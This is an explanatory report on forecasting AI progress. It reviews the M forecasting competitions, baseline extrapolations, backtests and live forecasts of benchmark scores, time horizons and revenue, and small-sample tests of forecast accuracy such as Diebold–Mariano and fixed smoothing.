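M2 most closely resembles AI forecasting because it had only 29 series and its forecasters worked in real time. They received feedback on their earlier forecasts and could question the companies that supplied the data. Their judgemental forecasts were no more accurate than purely statistical ones. But the companies had disguised their figures with multipliers, which may have made inside knowledge hard to use.

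In M3 the Theta method, itself a simple extrapolation, had an average percentage error 2.46 points below that of Naïve 2 and one point below that of ARIMA (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020, *The M4 competition*). Machine-learning methods did not at first improve on traditional statistical ones. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) compared popular machine-learning methods with eight traditional statistical methods on 1,045 monthly series from M3. The statistical methods were more accurate at every lead time and on both error measures, and needed much less computing.

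M4 was the first of the competitions in which a complex method clearly beat the simple ones. *The M4 Competition* (2020), the organisers' main account, covers 61 methods on 100,000 series. Sixteen methods beat the baseline, "Comb", which is the average of simple exponential smoothing, Holt's method and the damped trend. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, and according to Makridakis and Petropoulos his method's percentage error was 9.4% lower than Comb's. Of the six entries that relied on machine learning alone, none beat Comb and only one beat Naïve 2.

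Averages did well in M4. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The runner-up used machine learning only to weight its component forecasts. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) report in their editorial *The M4 competition* that the median of the top six entries was about as accurate as any of the six, and ranked better across series than any entry in the competition.

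In M5, teams forecast four weeks of Walmart's sales, from individual products in single stores up to the company total. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that 48.4% of the teams beat a forecast of no change, but only 415, or 7.5%, beat the best of 24 baselines. That baseline automatically chose an exponential smoothing method for each product in each store and added up the forecasts. The winner beat it by 22.4%, and all of the top 50 teams beat it by more than 14%.

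The 7.5% probably understates how often a careful team can beat the baseline, because many teams made only one submission. Kolassa (2021) considers this explanation in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, but points out that beating the baseline would still take real work. He adds that Walmart runs few promotions, which makes its sales unusually easy to forecast with exponential smoothing. Teams also had difficulty choosing which submission to enter. Counting each team's best submission, 672 teams would have beaten the baseline, but 257 of them chose a different one for the final score.

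M6 moved to financial markets, where teams forecast outcomes that had not happened yet. Every four weeks, they gave the probability that each of 100 shares and funds would end up in each fifth of the ranking by return. The baseline gave every fifth a probability of 20%. *The M6 forecasting competition*, the organisers' account by Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), reports that 38 of the 163 teams that took part from the start beat this baseline over the year. Only 11 also beat the baseline for investment returns. Inattention again explains part of the result, as 39 of the teams never updated their first submission.

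Three teams beat the M6 forecasting baseline of equal probabilities in all twelve rounds. A team with an even chance in each round would do that once in 4,096 attempts, so the expected number among 163 such teams is about 0.04. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for those three. Twelve non-overlapping rounds can identify a consistently better forecaster, even in a market where most teams lose to the baseline.

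### Where complexity won

The complex methods that won M4 and M5 learned from many series at once. Smyl's neural network shared parameters across series, and the M5 winners trained their models on thousands of products together. The M5 organisers call this cross-learning, and essentially all of the top 50 teams used it. It works when the series resemble one another. In M5 the series were daily, covered the same dates and came from the same shops, so a holiday pattern learned from one product helped forecast others.

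The M5 teams also had data on prices, promotions and calendar events. Among the baselines, adding such information reduced the error of exponential smoothing by about 6% and that of ARIMA by 13%. Even the complex winning methods used equal-weight averages. Im built 220 models and used the plain average of six for each series, while the third-placed team averaged 43 neural networks.

The top 50 methods averaged 40% less error than the best baseline for Walmart's total sales, but only about 3% less for individual products, where sales vary mostly by chance. Kolassa calculated that Im's method beat the baseline on just 58.5% of the series, and that the baseline beat all five winners on 19.3%. The official score gave more weight to high-revenue products, and the winners had tuned their methods to forecast those.

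*Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting*, a 2025 review, reports that machine learning tended to do better as the competitions went on. Pretrained time-series models such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos take cross-learning further by learning from large collections of series in advance and then forecasting a new one without any fitting. In principle, they could apply patterns from thousands of series to a short AI record. But few sales, traffic or weather series grow more than fourfold a year for a decade, as training compute has, so those patterns may not be relevant. A tester can run such a model on the logarithms of the data and compare it with the same baselines as any other method. The tester also needs to know when the model's training data end, because the data for a model trained in 2026 may include outcomes that a backtest from 2024 is supposed to hide.

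### Do the results carry over to AI trends?

The competitions' results are certain because they cover so many series. Suppose a method is as good as Im's and beats the baseline on 58.5% of independent series. With 42,840 series, its advantage is unmistakable. With only three, the baseline still wins on at least two 37% of the time. The method needs about 90 independent series to have a 95% chance of winning on the majority.

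Even M5 had fewer independent outcomes than its size suggests, because all its series covered the same four weeks and the totals for stores and states were sums of the product series. Researchers later tried the top-ranking approaches on other periods of the same data and found that the approaches performed inconsistently. Backtests of several AI benchmarks over one year have the same weakness, since a single surprising AI model can change every score.

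Short series are a smaller obstacle. The M4 forecasting competition included 23,000 yearly series, some with only 13 observations for fitting, about as many as METR's frontier trend has. David Shaub's entry, a plain average of three standard statistical methods, was one of the best on the yearly data. Petropoulos and Makridakis list it third, after leaving out teams connected with the organisers. So for a single short series with no closely related series, the competition evidence favours simple averages of standard methods.

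Forecasters of AI progress mostly lack the advantages that helped complex methods. Cross-learning needs many similar series. Researchers can borrow from the histories of other technologies, but those technologies resemble AI far less than one Walmart product resembles another. Training compute is the obvious counterpart to prices and promotions, but Costa found only seven AI models with both a compute estimate and a current time horizon.

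The competitions' evidence for damping is harder to apply because it comes largely from business and economic series, in which growth often fades, whereas METR's trend has so far sped up. Damping is still a useful baseline because it represents the possibility that the trend is about to slow, which constant growth rules out.

### Baselines for an AI trend forecast

No change is too weak to be a serious competitor for a series of records. Its error is still useful as a yardstick for the others, and four forecasts can serve as the real competition:

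- constant growth in logs over the whole record;
- constant growth in logs over a recent window, such as the last twelve months;
- damped growth, starting from the whole-record rate;
- the equal-weight average of the three in logs, which is their geometric mean.

The two constant-growth baselines cover the main disagreement about current trends, which is whether recent acceleration will last. The course text *Exponential Smoothing* presents Holt's method as a compromise between a single straight line and a trend drawn from only the two latest values. Here the average provides a similar compromise without any weights to tune. With the five AI models of the small backtest and Opus 4.5's release in November 2025 as the forecast origin, the baselines give:

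| Baseline | Forecast for November 2026 | Forecast for November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth since GPT-4 | 28 hours | about 800 hours |
| Constant growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 hours | about 4,400 hours |
| Damped growth, shrinking 10% a month | 13 hours | 18 hours |
| Equal-weight average in logs | 27 hours | about 400 hours |

The forecasts differ by a factor of four after one year and by more than two hundred after three. The damping factor has a large effect at long lead times. If growth shrinks by 3% a month instead of 10%, the damped forecast for 2028 rises from 18 hours to 107. The tester should therefore fix the damping factor and the length of the recent window before looking at any errors. The baselines should also use the same data as the method under test, including the same version of METR's tasks, because changing the tasks alone doubled the average error in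 the earlier example.

The same log formulas work for training compute, but the Epoch Capabilities Index rises roughly in a straight line, so constant drift works there without logarithms. For a benchmark score, constant drift can be applied to the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which keeps forecasts below 100%. If the best score rises from 40% to 60% in a year, constant drift in log-odds gives 77% for the next year and 88% for the year after. A straight line through the percentages would give 80% and then 100%.

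Baselines also help in judging a live forecast on the day it appears. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours. Before METR changed its tasks, its estimates were 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 289 minutes for Opus 4.5. Extending the average growth rate between those two estimates to 31 December 2026 gives 24.4 hours. Cotra's median and the baseline will therefore have almost the same error whatever the outcome, so comparing them can't show whether her judgement added anything. Any advantage would have to come from the range she gave around her median, because the baseline is a single number.

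## How have methods for forecasting AI progress done, in backtests and afterwards?

Researchers have backtested a few methods for forecasting AI progress, and several live forecasts have reached their target dates since the end of 2025. The researchers who ran the most thorough backtest chose a method that had typically missed benchmark scores by less than 10 points when forecasting a few months ahead. Over the next year, that method's forecasts were off by 6 points on one benchmark and 16 on another. On a third, the forecast was 0.73 and AI models scored 1.13.

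### Forecasts from training compute

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), David Owen tested whether a language model's training compute predicts its benchmark scores. Raw compute is a poor guide, because one developer may spend it on a large model with little training text and another on a small model with a lot. Owen corrected for this with a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. It estimates a model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, from its number of parameters $N$ and the amount of training text $D$:

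$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the other constants are fitted to many training runs. For each model, the tester looks for the combination of $N$ and $D$ that gives the same loss with the least training compute. That compute, about $6ND$ operations, is the model's scaled compute.

Owen left out the models with the most compute, fitted an S-shaped curve to the other models' scores against scaled compute, and used it to predict the missing scores. His data covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, across a 100,000-fold range of compute. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, predictions across a tenfold rise in compute missed by 6 percentage points on average. The average error on single tasks was 18 points, according to Owen's full paper. More than half of the tasks had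 errors below 10 points, so a minority of large misses pulls the average up. The single-task fits still beat a baseline, the average score on each task. Owen warned that the method needs some progress to work from, since a curve fitted only to models near the bottom of the scale can't predict when a steep rise will start.

Owen held out the largest models, which are not always the newest, so his test splits the data by compute rather than by date as an ordinary backtest does. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, and at that rate a tenfold rise takes about 17 months. But a forecaster who wants a date must also predict compute, and any error in that prediction adds to the 6-point error.

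Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed another compute-based method in 2024, which they called observational scaling laws. They took models that others had already trained and looked for a common factor in their scores. The first principal component, or PC-1, is a weighted sum of a model's benchmark scores,

$$\text{PC-1}_m=\sum_b w_b\, s_{m,b}$$

with the weights $w_b$ chosen so that this one number captures as much as possible of the variation between models. It explained around 80% of the variance. Within a family of models, which share a training recipe but differ in size, PC-1 rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, and each family has its own line.

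A line fitted to the smaller models in a family can predict a larger model in the same family. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, point out that this method can't predict a family that doesn't exist yet, because it needs test results from several of that family's models. Reusing an old family's line would leave out improvements in training methods between families, so the forecasts would be too low.

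### Six methods and 38 AI models

Pimpale and colleagues wanted a method that works for frontier models, whose developers publish little about them. They compared six. Two go straight from an input, either the release date or the logarithm of scaled compute, to a benchmark score by way of an S-shaped curve. The other four have an intermediate step. They first predict a general measure of capability $z$ from the input $x$ with a straight line, and then predict the score $y$ from that measure:

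$$z=cx+d,\qquad y=\sigma(ez+f)$$

The capability measure is either PC-1 or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to frontier models, those that no earlier model had outscored. They fitted the S-shaped curve to all models because they assumed that equally capable models get the same benchmark score, whether or not they are at the frontier.

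The backtest used the scores of 38 AI models on six benchmarks, taken from a public leaderboard of open-weight models. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method on the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it on the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. This is a rolling-origin test with three origins and an expanding window. The table gives the RMSE on frontier models, where 0.1 is ten percentage points.

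| Intermediate step | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Forecasting from release date through PC-1 did best in the backtest. For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the runner-up, which goes from release date through Elo, because nearly every frontier model has an Elo rating while many lack the benchmark scores needed to compute PC-1. The gap between the two methods (0.082 and 0.095) is too small to matter with so few outcomes. However, Elo ratings depend on which other models are in the pool, so an Elo forecast for 2026 refers to the pool of early 2025.

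Release date did well here even though it was the worst of four measures in a separate test on all models, with an RMSE of 0.146 against 0.068 for PC-1. This is probably because developers release small models all the time, so release date is a poor guide to a model picked at random but a much better guide to the best model available at that date.

Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that some of their test windows lasted only two months. If the 38 models are sorted by the release dates in the paper's appendix into groups of ten, ten, nine and nine, the test windows run from January to April 2024, from April to June, and from June to September. The backtest therefore covers the six methods' performance only in those nine months, before OpenAI released o1 and developers turned to reasoning models. All 38 models have open weights, whereas 11 of the 17 models behind the later forecasts are closed.

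The paper does not compare the six methods with a "no change" forecast, but its appendix lists every model's scores, so a reader can roughly reconstruct that baseline. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, the best score at the first origin was 41%, and the only new record in the following window was 45%. At the second origin the best score was 45%, and the new records were 52% and 54%. In the last window the record rose from 54% to 56%. A no-change forecast misses these four records by 4, 7, 9 and 2 points, for an RMSE of 0.061.

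Across all six benchmarks, a no-change forecast has an RMSE of about 0.06 to 0.11, depending on how one averages the errors, treats tied scores and draws the group boundaries. The best published error, 0.082, and the chosen method's 0.095 both fall within that range, so the backtest gives no reason to think that any of the six methods beats a no-change forecast over two or three months. Some of the outcomes are also doubtful. The appendix lists Qwen2.5-72B at 1% on the hardest questions of the MATH benchmark, where the previous model in the series scored 38%, which probably reflects a scoring problem. If so, the error removed the last window's best chance of a new record on MATH.

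A forecast of no change is hard to beat over two months because the record barely moves in that time. It is easier to beat over a year, as it was in 2025.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues used their chosen method to forecast scores for January 2026 on three benchmarks that test AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from Python software projects. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a solution by human experts gets 1.

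An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Pimpale and colleagues built a simple one with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped each attempt after 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold and 62% with the best public one. So they made one forecast for their simple scaffold, from 17 models they tested themselves, and another that added the best scores from public leaderboards. For RE-Bench they made only one forecast, from METR's scores for eight models.

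At about the same time, the AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI and the AI Digest later analysed the results together. The survey also covered OSWorld, a set of 361 everyday computer tasks, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Pimpale and colleagues, simple scaffold | Pimpale and colleagues, best scaffold | Survey median | Result at the end of 2025 |
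|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | none | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | none | none | 40% | 40.7% |

The last column lists the best published results, so it is a fair test only of the best-scaffold forecasts. Those were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The survey median was 7 points too high and 20 points too low. Extrapolation therefore did about as well on these two benchmarks as the survey's respondents, who were mostly junior AI professionals, but the respondents did far better on RE-Bench.

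The no-change baseline shows how much either approach added. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open, and its 72% on SWE-bench Verified was only 9 points below the result a year later. Repeating that score would have been almost as close as the survey median. The forecasters improved most on the baseline where scores changed most. Repeating the opening score would have missed by 47 points on Cybench and 48 on OSWorld.

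The extrapolation failed most clearly on RE-Bench. The forecast of 0.73 was based on scores from a scaffold that METR had not put much effort into, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that the forecast might be too low for that reason. They also warned that the method ignored the new reasoning models. Progress on RE-Bench and Cybench was faster than forecast, as both warnings suggested, but progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower. Fitting an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench also requires a guess at the highest possible score, where the curve levels off. Pimpale and colleagues assumed 1.67, whereas Epoch AI calculated 1.82 from the individual tasks.

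The figures in the table are only roughly comparable. The survey opened in December 2024, so some respondents answered before o3 was announced and others after, while Pimpale and colleagues published in February 2025 and forecast scores for January 2026. The RE-Bench score of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. The Cybench score is from Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of 39 tasks, so each task is worth 2.6 percentage points. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI raised its end-of-year figure from 66.3% to 72.6% after first publishing its analysis. On FrontierMath, the 24% after o3 came from OpenAI's own test and the 40.7% from Epoch AI's, which tends to give lower scores (its best figure for o3 was 18.7%).

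FrontierMath also shows how a median can look better than the forecasts behind it. The survey median of 40% was almost exactly right, but according to Epoch AI, the median of the forecasts made before o3's release was around 30% below the final result, and the median of those made afterwards was around 10% above it. The two groups' errors partly cancelled, as they are meant to when forecasts are averaged. But a survey that closed a few weeks earlier would have been far off, so whether the forecasters looked skilful depended on the forecast origin.

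The same people did worse on revenue than on the benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. This was partly because the organisers had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024, while the true figure at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to grow two to three times a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even threefold growth from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

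### Forecast dates for passing a threshold

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when each benchmark would reach a fixed level. They randomly resampled their data 10,000 times, refitted the method each time, and used the spread of the resulting dates to form a 95% interval.

| Threshold | Central estimate, best scaffold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
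| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| 1.0 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

RE-Bench had only one set of scores, so the estimate for it reflects METR's modest scaffolds. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 means that AI models passed the threshold by the end of 2025, at least a year before the central estimate. If they first passed it in August 2025 or later, that date is inside the interval. The method could therefore count as right about the date despite missing the January score by 0.40, because its interval spans almost eight years.

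The end-of-year results also limit the other two dates. SWE-bench Verified stood at 80.9% in December 2025, so the first three months of its interval passed without the forecast score being reached, and the central estimate of March 2026 can have been at most about two months too late. On Cybench, reaching 90% means solving 36 of Anthropic's 39 tasks, four more than Opus 4.5 solved. Scores on that benchmark rose 47 points in 2025, and its interval, which starts in April 2026, assumed at least three more months below 90%. The central estimates with the simple scaffold, January 2028 for SWE-bench Verified and June 2027 for Cybench, can't be scored against the best published results.

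### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. It describes how AI might progress month by month until AI systems automate AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Because it gives numbers for particular dates, the group can grade it as a live forecast.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated a pace for each quantity, where 1 means reality is keeping to the AI 2027 scenario's schedule and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario had a leading company at $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI reached that in October. On the simplest reading, a step that should have taken two months took six, a pace of about a third. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was also slow, with a best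 score of 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had it rising from 72% to 85%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion.

The AI Futures Project put progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions are about compute, which has mostly kept to schedule. The project preferred the category average because it thinks compute is a weaker indicator than capabilities of how close the scenario is.

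The choice of aggregate changes the dates. The scenario's final acceleration begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the acceleration would begin in December 2027. At the median of 84% it would begin in May 2027, and at 58%, the lowest of the aggregates, in April 2028. All of these dates come from the same data and assume that the pace in 2025 will hold. The AI Futures Project, however, expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which pushed its own estimate back to mid-2028.

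The time horizon received two grades, 1.04 and 0.66, because the authors compared the same measurements with two forecast curves. They used METR's 80% time horizon, which is based on a success rate of 80% instead of 50%, and adjusted it for the change in METR's tasks. The 0.66 uses the curve that the team originally showed in a graph, which contained an error. The 1.04 uses a central path from the team's April 2025 timelines model, which the authors picked from the paths in which AI reaches the level of a superhuman coder in March 2027.

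So time horizons have grown a third more slowly than forecast if judged by the team's graph, but are slightly ahead of forecast if judged by its model. The graph is the better standard for a live forecast, because people could see it before the outcomes existed. The curve taken from the model is a better guide to what the model implied, but somebody had to choose it from the model's many paths, and the model had flaws of its own. The AI Futures Project adds that if it had used its newer model in April 2025, the grade would have fallen between the two.

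The team graded the scenario again in August and put reality at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, up from 65% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). It is unclear from these two figures how much of the increase is real, because the list of predictions also changed. The AI Futures Project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, did not grade the one about the largest Chinese company's compute, and began to estimate separately how much AI speeds up research inside and outside the leading companies. The dropped benchmark predictions included the slow SWE-bench Verified result, while the dropped compute predictions included some that were on schedule.

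One of the lowest grades in August was for AI's effect on the speed of AI software research, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the effect's starting size. But three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) considered a new METR estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario.

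The team's own forecasting model also failed here. In August, its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that the factor would be at least 1.7 in November. But the outcome is a single uncertain estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3, so it is too early to say how far wrong the model was.

The team's long-range dates moved a lot during the year. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's human software engineers was late 2029. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it was mid-2028 by April, and in August it was November 2027. Each revision followed new evidence, so the changes were reasonable, but a shift of about two years within eight months is a reason for caution in relying on any one of these dates.

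### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey with forecasts she gave on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 was announced. In a January 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been too optimistic on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and far too pessimistic on revenue. Her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was too low by almost half, so a high rank in the survey did not rule out a large error on a key quantity.

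The same post contains her forecasts for the end of 2026, including the median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon. Seven weeks later, Cotra said this already felt much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. On a log scale, that was more than halfway from Opus 4.5's time horizon to her forecast, with ten months of the year left. She gave more weight to the model's ability to solve 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

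In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR found that public AI models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. With a few weeks of the year left, Cotra's January median is off from that figure by a factor of 1.1, and her March revision by a factor of at least 3.7. The constant-growth baseline from the previous section gave 28 hours for the same month.

However, the 27-hour figure doesn't reliably answer the question Cotra asked. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would have grown to about 54 hours in a year. A likely reason for the gap is that the new tasks give a lower time horizon than the old ones would for the same model. If so, the January forecast was less accurate than it looks. Cotra noted in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately.

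She also forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score in January was 154, and the index had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Her median for the end of 2026 was 169, within a point of what constant drift gives. The record had reached 174 by November, so she had predicted 15 of the 20 points gained, while a no-change forecast would have predicted none. This measure has also changed, as Epoch AI now fits the index to 59 benchmarks, up from 37 when she made the forecast.

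## Can a test tell two forecasts apart with only a few errors to compare?

Pimpale and colleagues' extrapolation predicted 2025 scores slightly more accurately than the survey median on two benchmarks and much less accurately on a third. Before trusting either approach for 2027, a reader would want to know how easily chance could produce these results. Economists have a standard test for this, but it was designed for long records, and statisticians have spent thirty years correcting it for short ones.

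### The Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the test in 1995. It needs only the errors of two methods on the same outcomes, so it works for survey answers as well as for fitted curves. The tester chooses a loss function $L$, such as the absolute or the squared error, and calculates a loss differential for each outcome:

$$d_t = L(e_{1t}) - L(e_{2t})$$

A positive differential means method 1 did worse on that outcome. The null hypothesis is that the two methods are equally accurate, which would make the differentials average zero in the long run. The test checks whether their observed average, $\bar d$, is further from zero than chance would explain.

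The answer depends on how uncertain $\bar d$ is. Errors from overlapping forecasts are correlated, so the test uses the long-run variance, which adds the covariances between neighbouring differentials to their ordinary variance. With $\gamma_j$ for the covariance between differentials $j$ places apart, and $h$ for the number of steps ahead,

$$\hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j,\qquad DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/n}}$$

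The sum stops at $h-1$ because the errors of the best possible forecasts are uncorrelated when they are more than $h-1$ periods apart. If $DM$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the tester rejects the hypothesis of equal accuracy at the 5% level.

In the small backtest from the first section, constant growth missed the three records by 47, 10 and 37 minutes, and damped growth missed them by 49, 31 and 0. The loss differentials are −2, −21 and 37 minutes, which average 4.7 in favour of damped growth. If we treat the forecasts as one step ahead, $\hat\omega^2$ is the plain variance, 583, and the standard error is 13.9. The test statistic is 0.33, so the three errors give no reason to prefer either method.

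### Too many false alarms

When two forecasts are equally accurate, a test at the 5% level should reject equal accuracy only 5% of the time. The original test rejects it more often than that when there are few forecast errors to compare.

The normal distribution's threshold of 1.96 applies when the variance is known, but a variance estimated from eight numbers may be far too small by chance. With eight independent, normally distributed differentials, the original test rejects a true null hypothesis about 11% of the time.

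Correlation between errors makes the problem worse. The tester estimates the covariances around the sample's own average, which shifts with the data, so the estimated long-run variance tends to be too low. The online appendix to Laura Coroneo and Fabrizio Iacone's *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (2020) measures the effect in simulations. With 40 errors, the standard 5% test gave false alarms in 7.5% of cases when only neighbouring errors were correlated, and in 17% when errors up to five places apart were correlated. With 120 errors, the rates were 5.8% and 8.5%.

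In 1997 David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction. They multiply the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compare it with Student's t distribution on $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which has wider tails than the normal. For eight forecasts one step ahead, the factor is √(7/8), or 0.94. For eight forecasts four steps ahead, it is √(2.5/8), or 0.56.

In the simple case of uncorrelated differentials, the square of the factor is roughly the share of the true variance that the estimate captures on average. With eight errors, that share is only 31% at four steps ahead. The t threshold for eight errors is 2.36, so the original statistic has to exceed 2.5 at one step ahead and 4.2 at four steps ahead. For 24 monthly forecasts made a year ahead, the factor is 0.52 and the original statistic has to reach almost 4.

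When $h$ is 1, the corrected test is the same as the ordinary paired t-test. In the small backtest, the correction lowers the test statistic from 0.33 to 0.27, and the threshold for significance with three errors is 4.30.

### Variances below zero

The estimate above can be negative, even though a true variance can't. Suppose four forecasts made two steps ahead give loss differentials of 3, 1, 3 and 1. The average is 2, so the deviations from it are 1, −1, 1 and −1. The plain variance is 1 and the covariance between neighbours is −0.75, so the estimated long-run variance is 1 + 2 × (−0.75) = −0.5. The test requires the square root of this estimate, so it gives no result, even though method 1 did worse all four times.

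Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated how often the variance estimate is negative. With eight errors from forecasts made six steps ahead, it was negative in 37% to 42% of runs in which the two methods were equally accurate. With 64 errors, it was negative in less than 2%. They also simulated the set-up of a published study of euro-area inflation, with 21 quarterly forecasts made three years ahead, and got a negative variance about a third of the time. A backtest of monthly forecasts of AI progress made a year ahead has the same lead time of 12 steps and, so far, a record of about the same length.

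Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the test statistic infinite, so the test always rejects equal accuracy. In the simulations, this rule gave a nominal 10% test a false alarm rate of up to 47%. Counting a negative estimate as "no difference found" kept the rate at 16% or below but made real differences harder to detect.

### A wider threshold

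Coroneo and Iacone's solution is to estimate the variance in a way that can't go negative, and to admit how little information it uses. Their estimate comes from the slow waves in the series of loss differentials. The first wave completes one cycle over the whole sample, the second completes two, and so on. If good and bad spells last a long time, the slow waves are large, and so is the uncertainty of the average:

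$$I(\lambda_j)=\left|\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}\sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t\,e^{-i\lambda_j t}\right|^2,\quad \lambda_j=\frac{2\pi j}{n},\qquad \hat\omega^2=\frac{2\pi}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}I(\lambda_j)$$

Every term is a square, so the sum is never negative. Each wave contributes two numbers, a sine part and a cosine part, so the test uses a t distribution with only $2m$ degrees of freedom. Coroneo and Iacone recommend setting $m$ to the cube root of $n$, rounded down, which gives $m = 3$ and a 5% threshold of 2.45 for 40 errors, or $m = 2$ and a threshold of 2.78 for eight. Statisticians call this fixed smoothing because the theory keeps $m$ fixed instead of letting it grow with the sample. In the simulations with 40 errors, this version gave false alarms in about 4% of cases, however far the correlation reached.

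Coroneo and Iacone re-examined the well-known result that professional forecasters beat a forecast of no change. They compared the median forecast in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters with that baseline over 120 quarters, from 1987 to 2016. The professionals' advantage at short lead times survived the stricter fixed-smoothing test over the whole period, but much of it did not in the last 40 quarters. For the current quarter's unemployment rate, the original test gave a statistic of 2.83, which looks decisive, while the fixed-smoothing test gave 1.57. The original test assumed that forecasts of the current quarter have uncorrelated errors, but the loss differentials of neighbouring quarters had a correlation of 0.67, mostly because the baseline kept missing in the same direction.

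The European Central Bank's survey had only 44 quarters of data. The original test found an advantage for the professionals in three of the six combinations of variable and lead time. With fixed smoothing, the advantage remained only for output growth two years ahead, and only on one of the two versions of the test. Coroneo and Iacone concluded that the professionals' apparent skill was partly spurious.

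*ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) presents a package for the statistical language R that runs the standard and corrected tests side by side on a list of loss differentials. Its running example compares US professionals' forecasts of current-quarter output growth with a no-change forecast over the last 40 quarters. Three standard tests reject equal accuracy at the 5% level, and four alternatives do not. Two of the tests give almost the same statistic, 2.24 and 2.26, but only the smaller one is significant because its threshold is lower. Shin and Schor advise trusting the fixed-smoothing results in such cases. The package also plots the result for each possible smoothing setting, and in this example only the three lightest settings reject.

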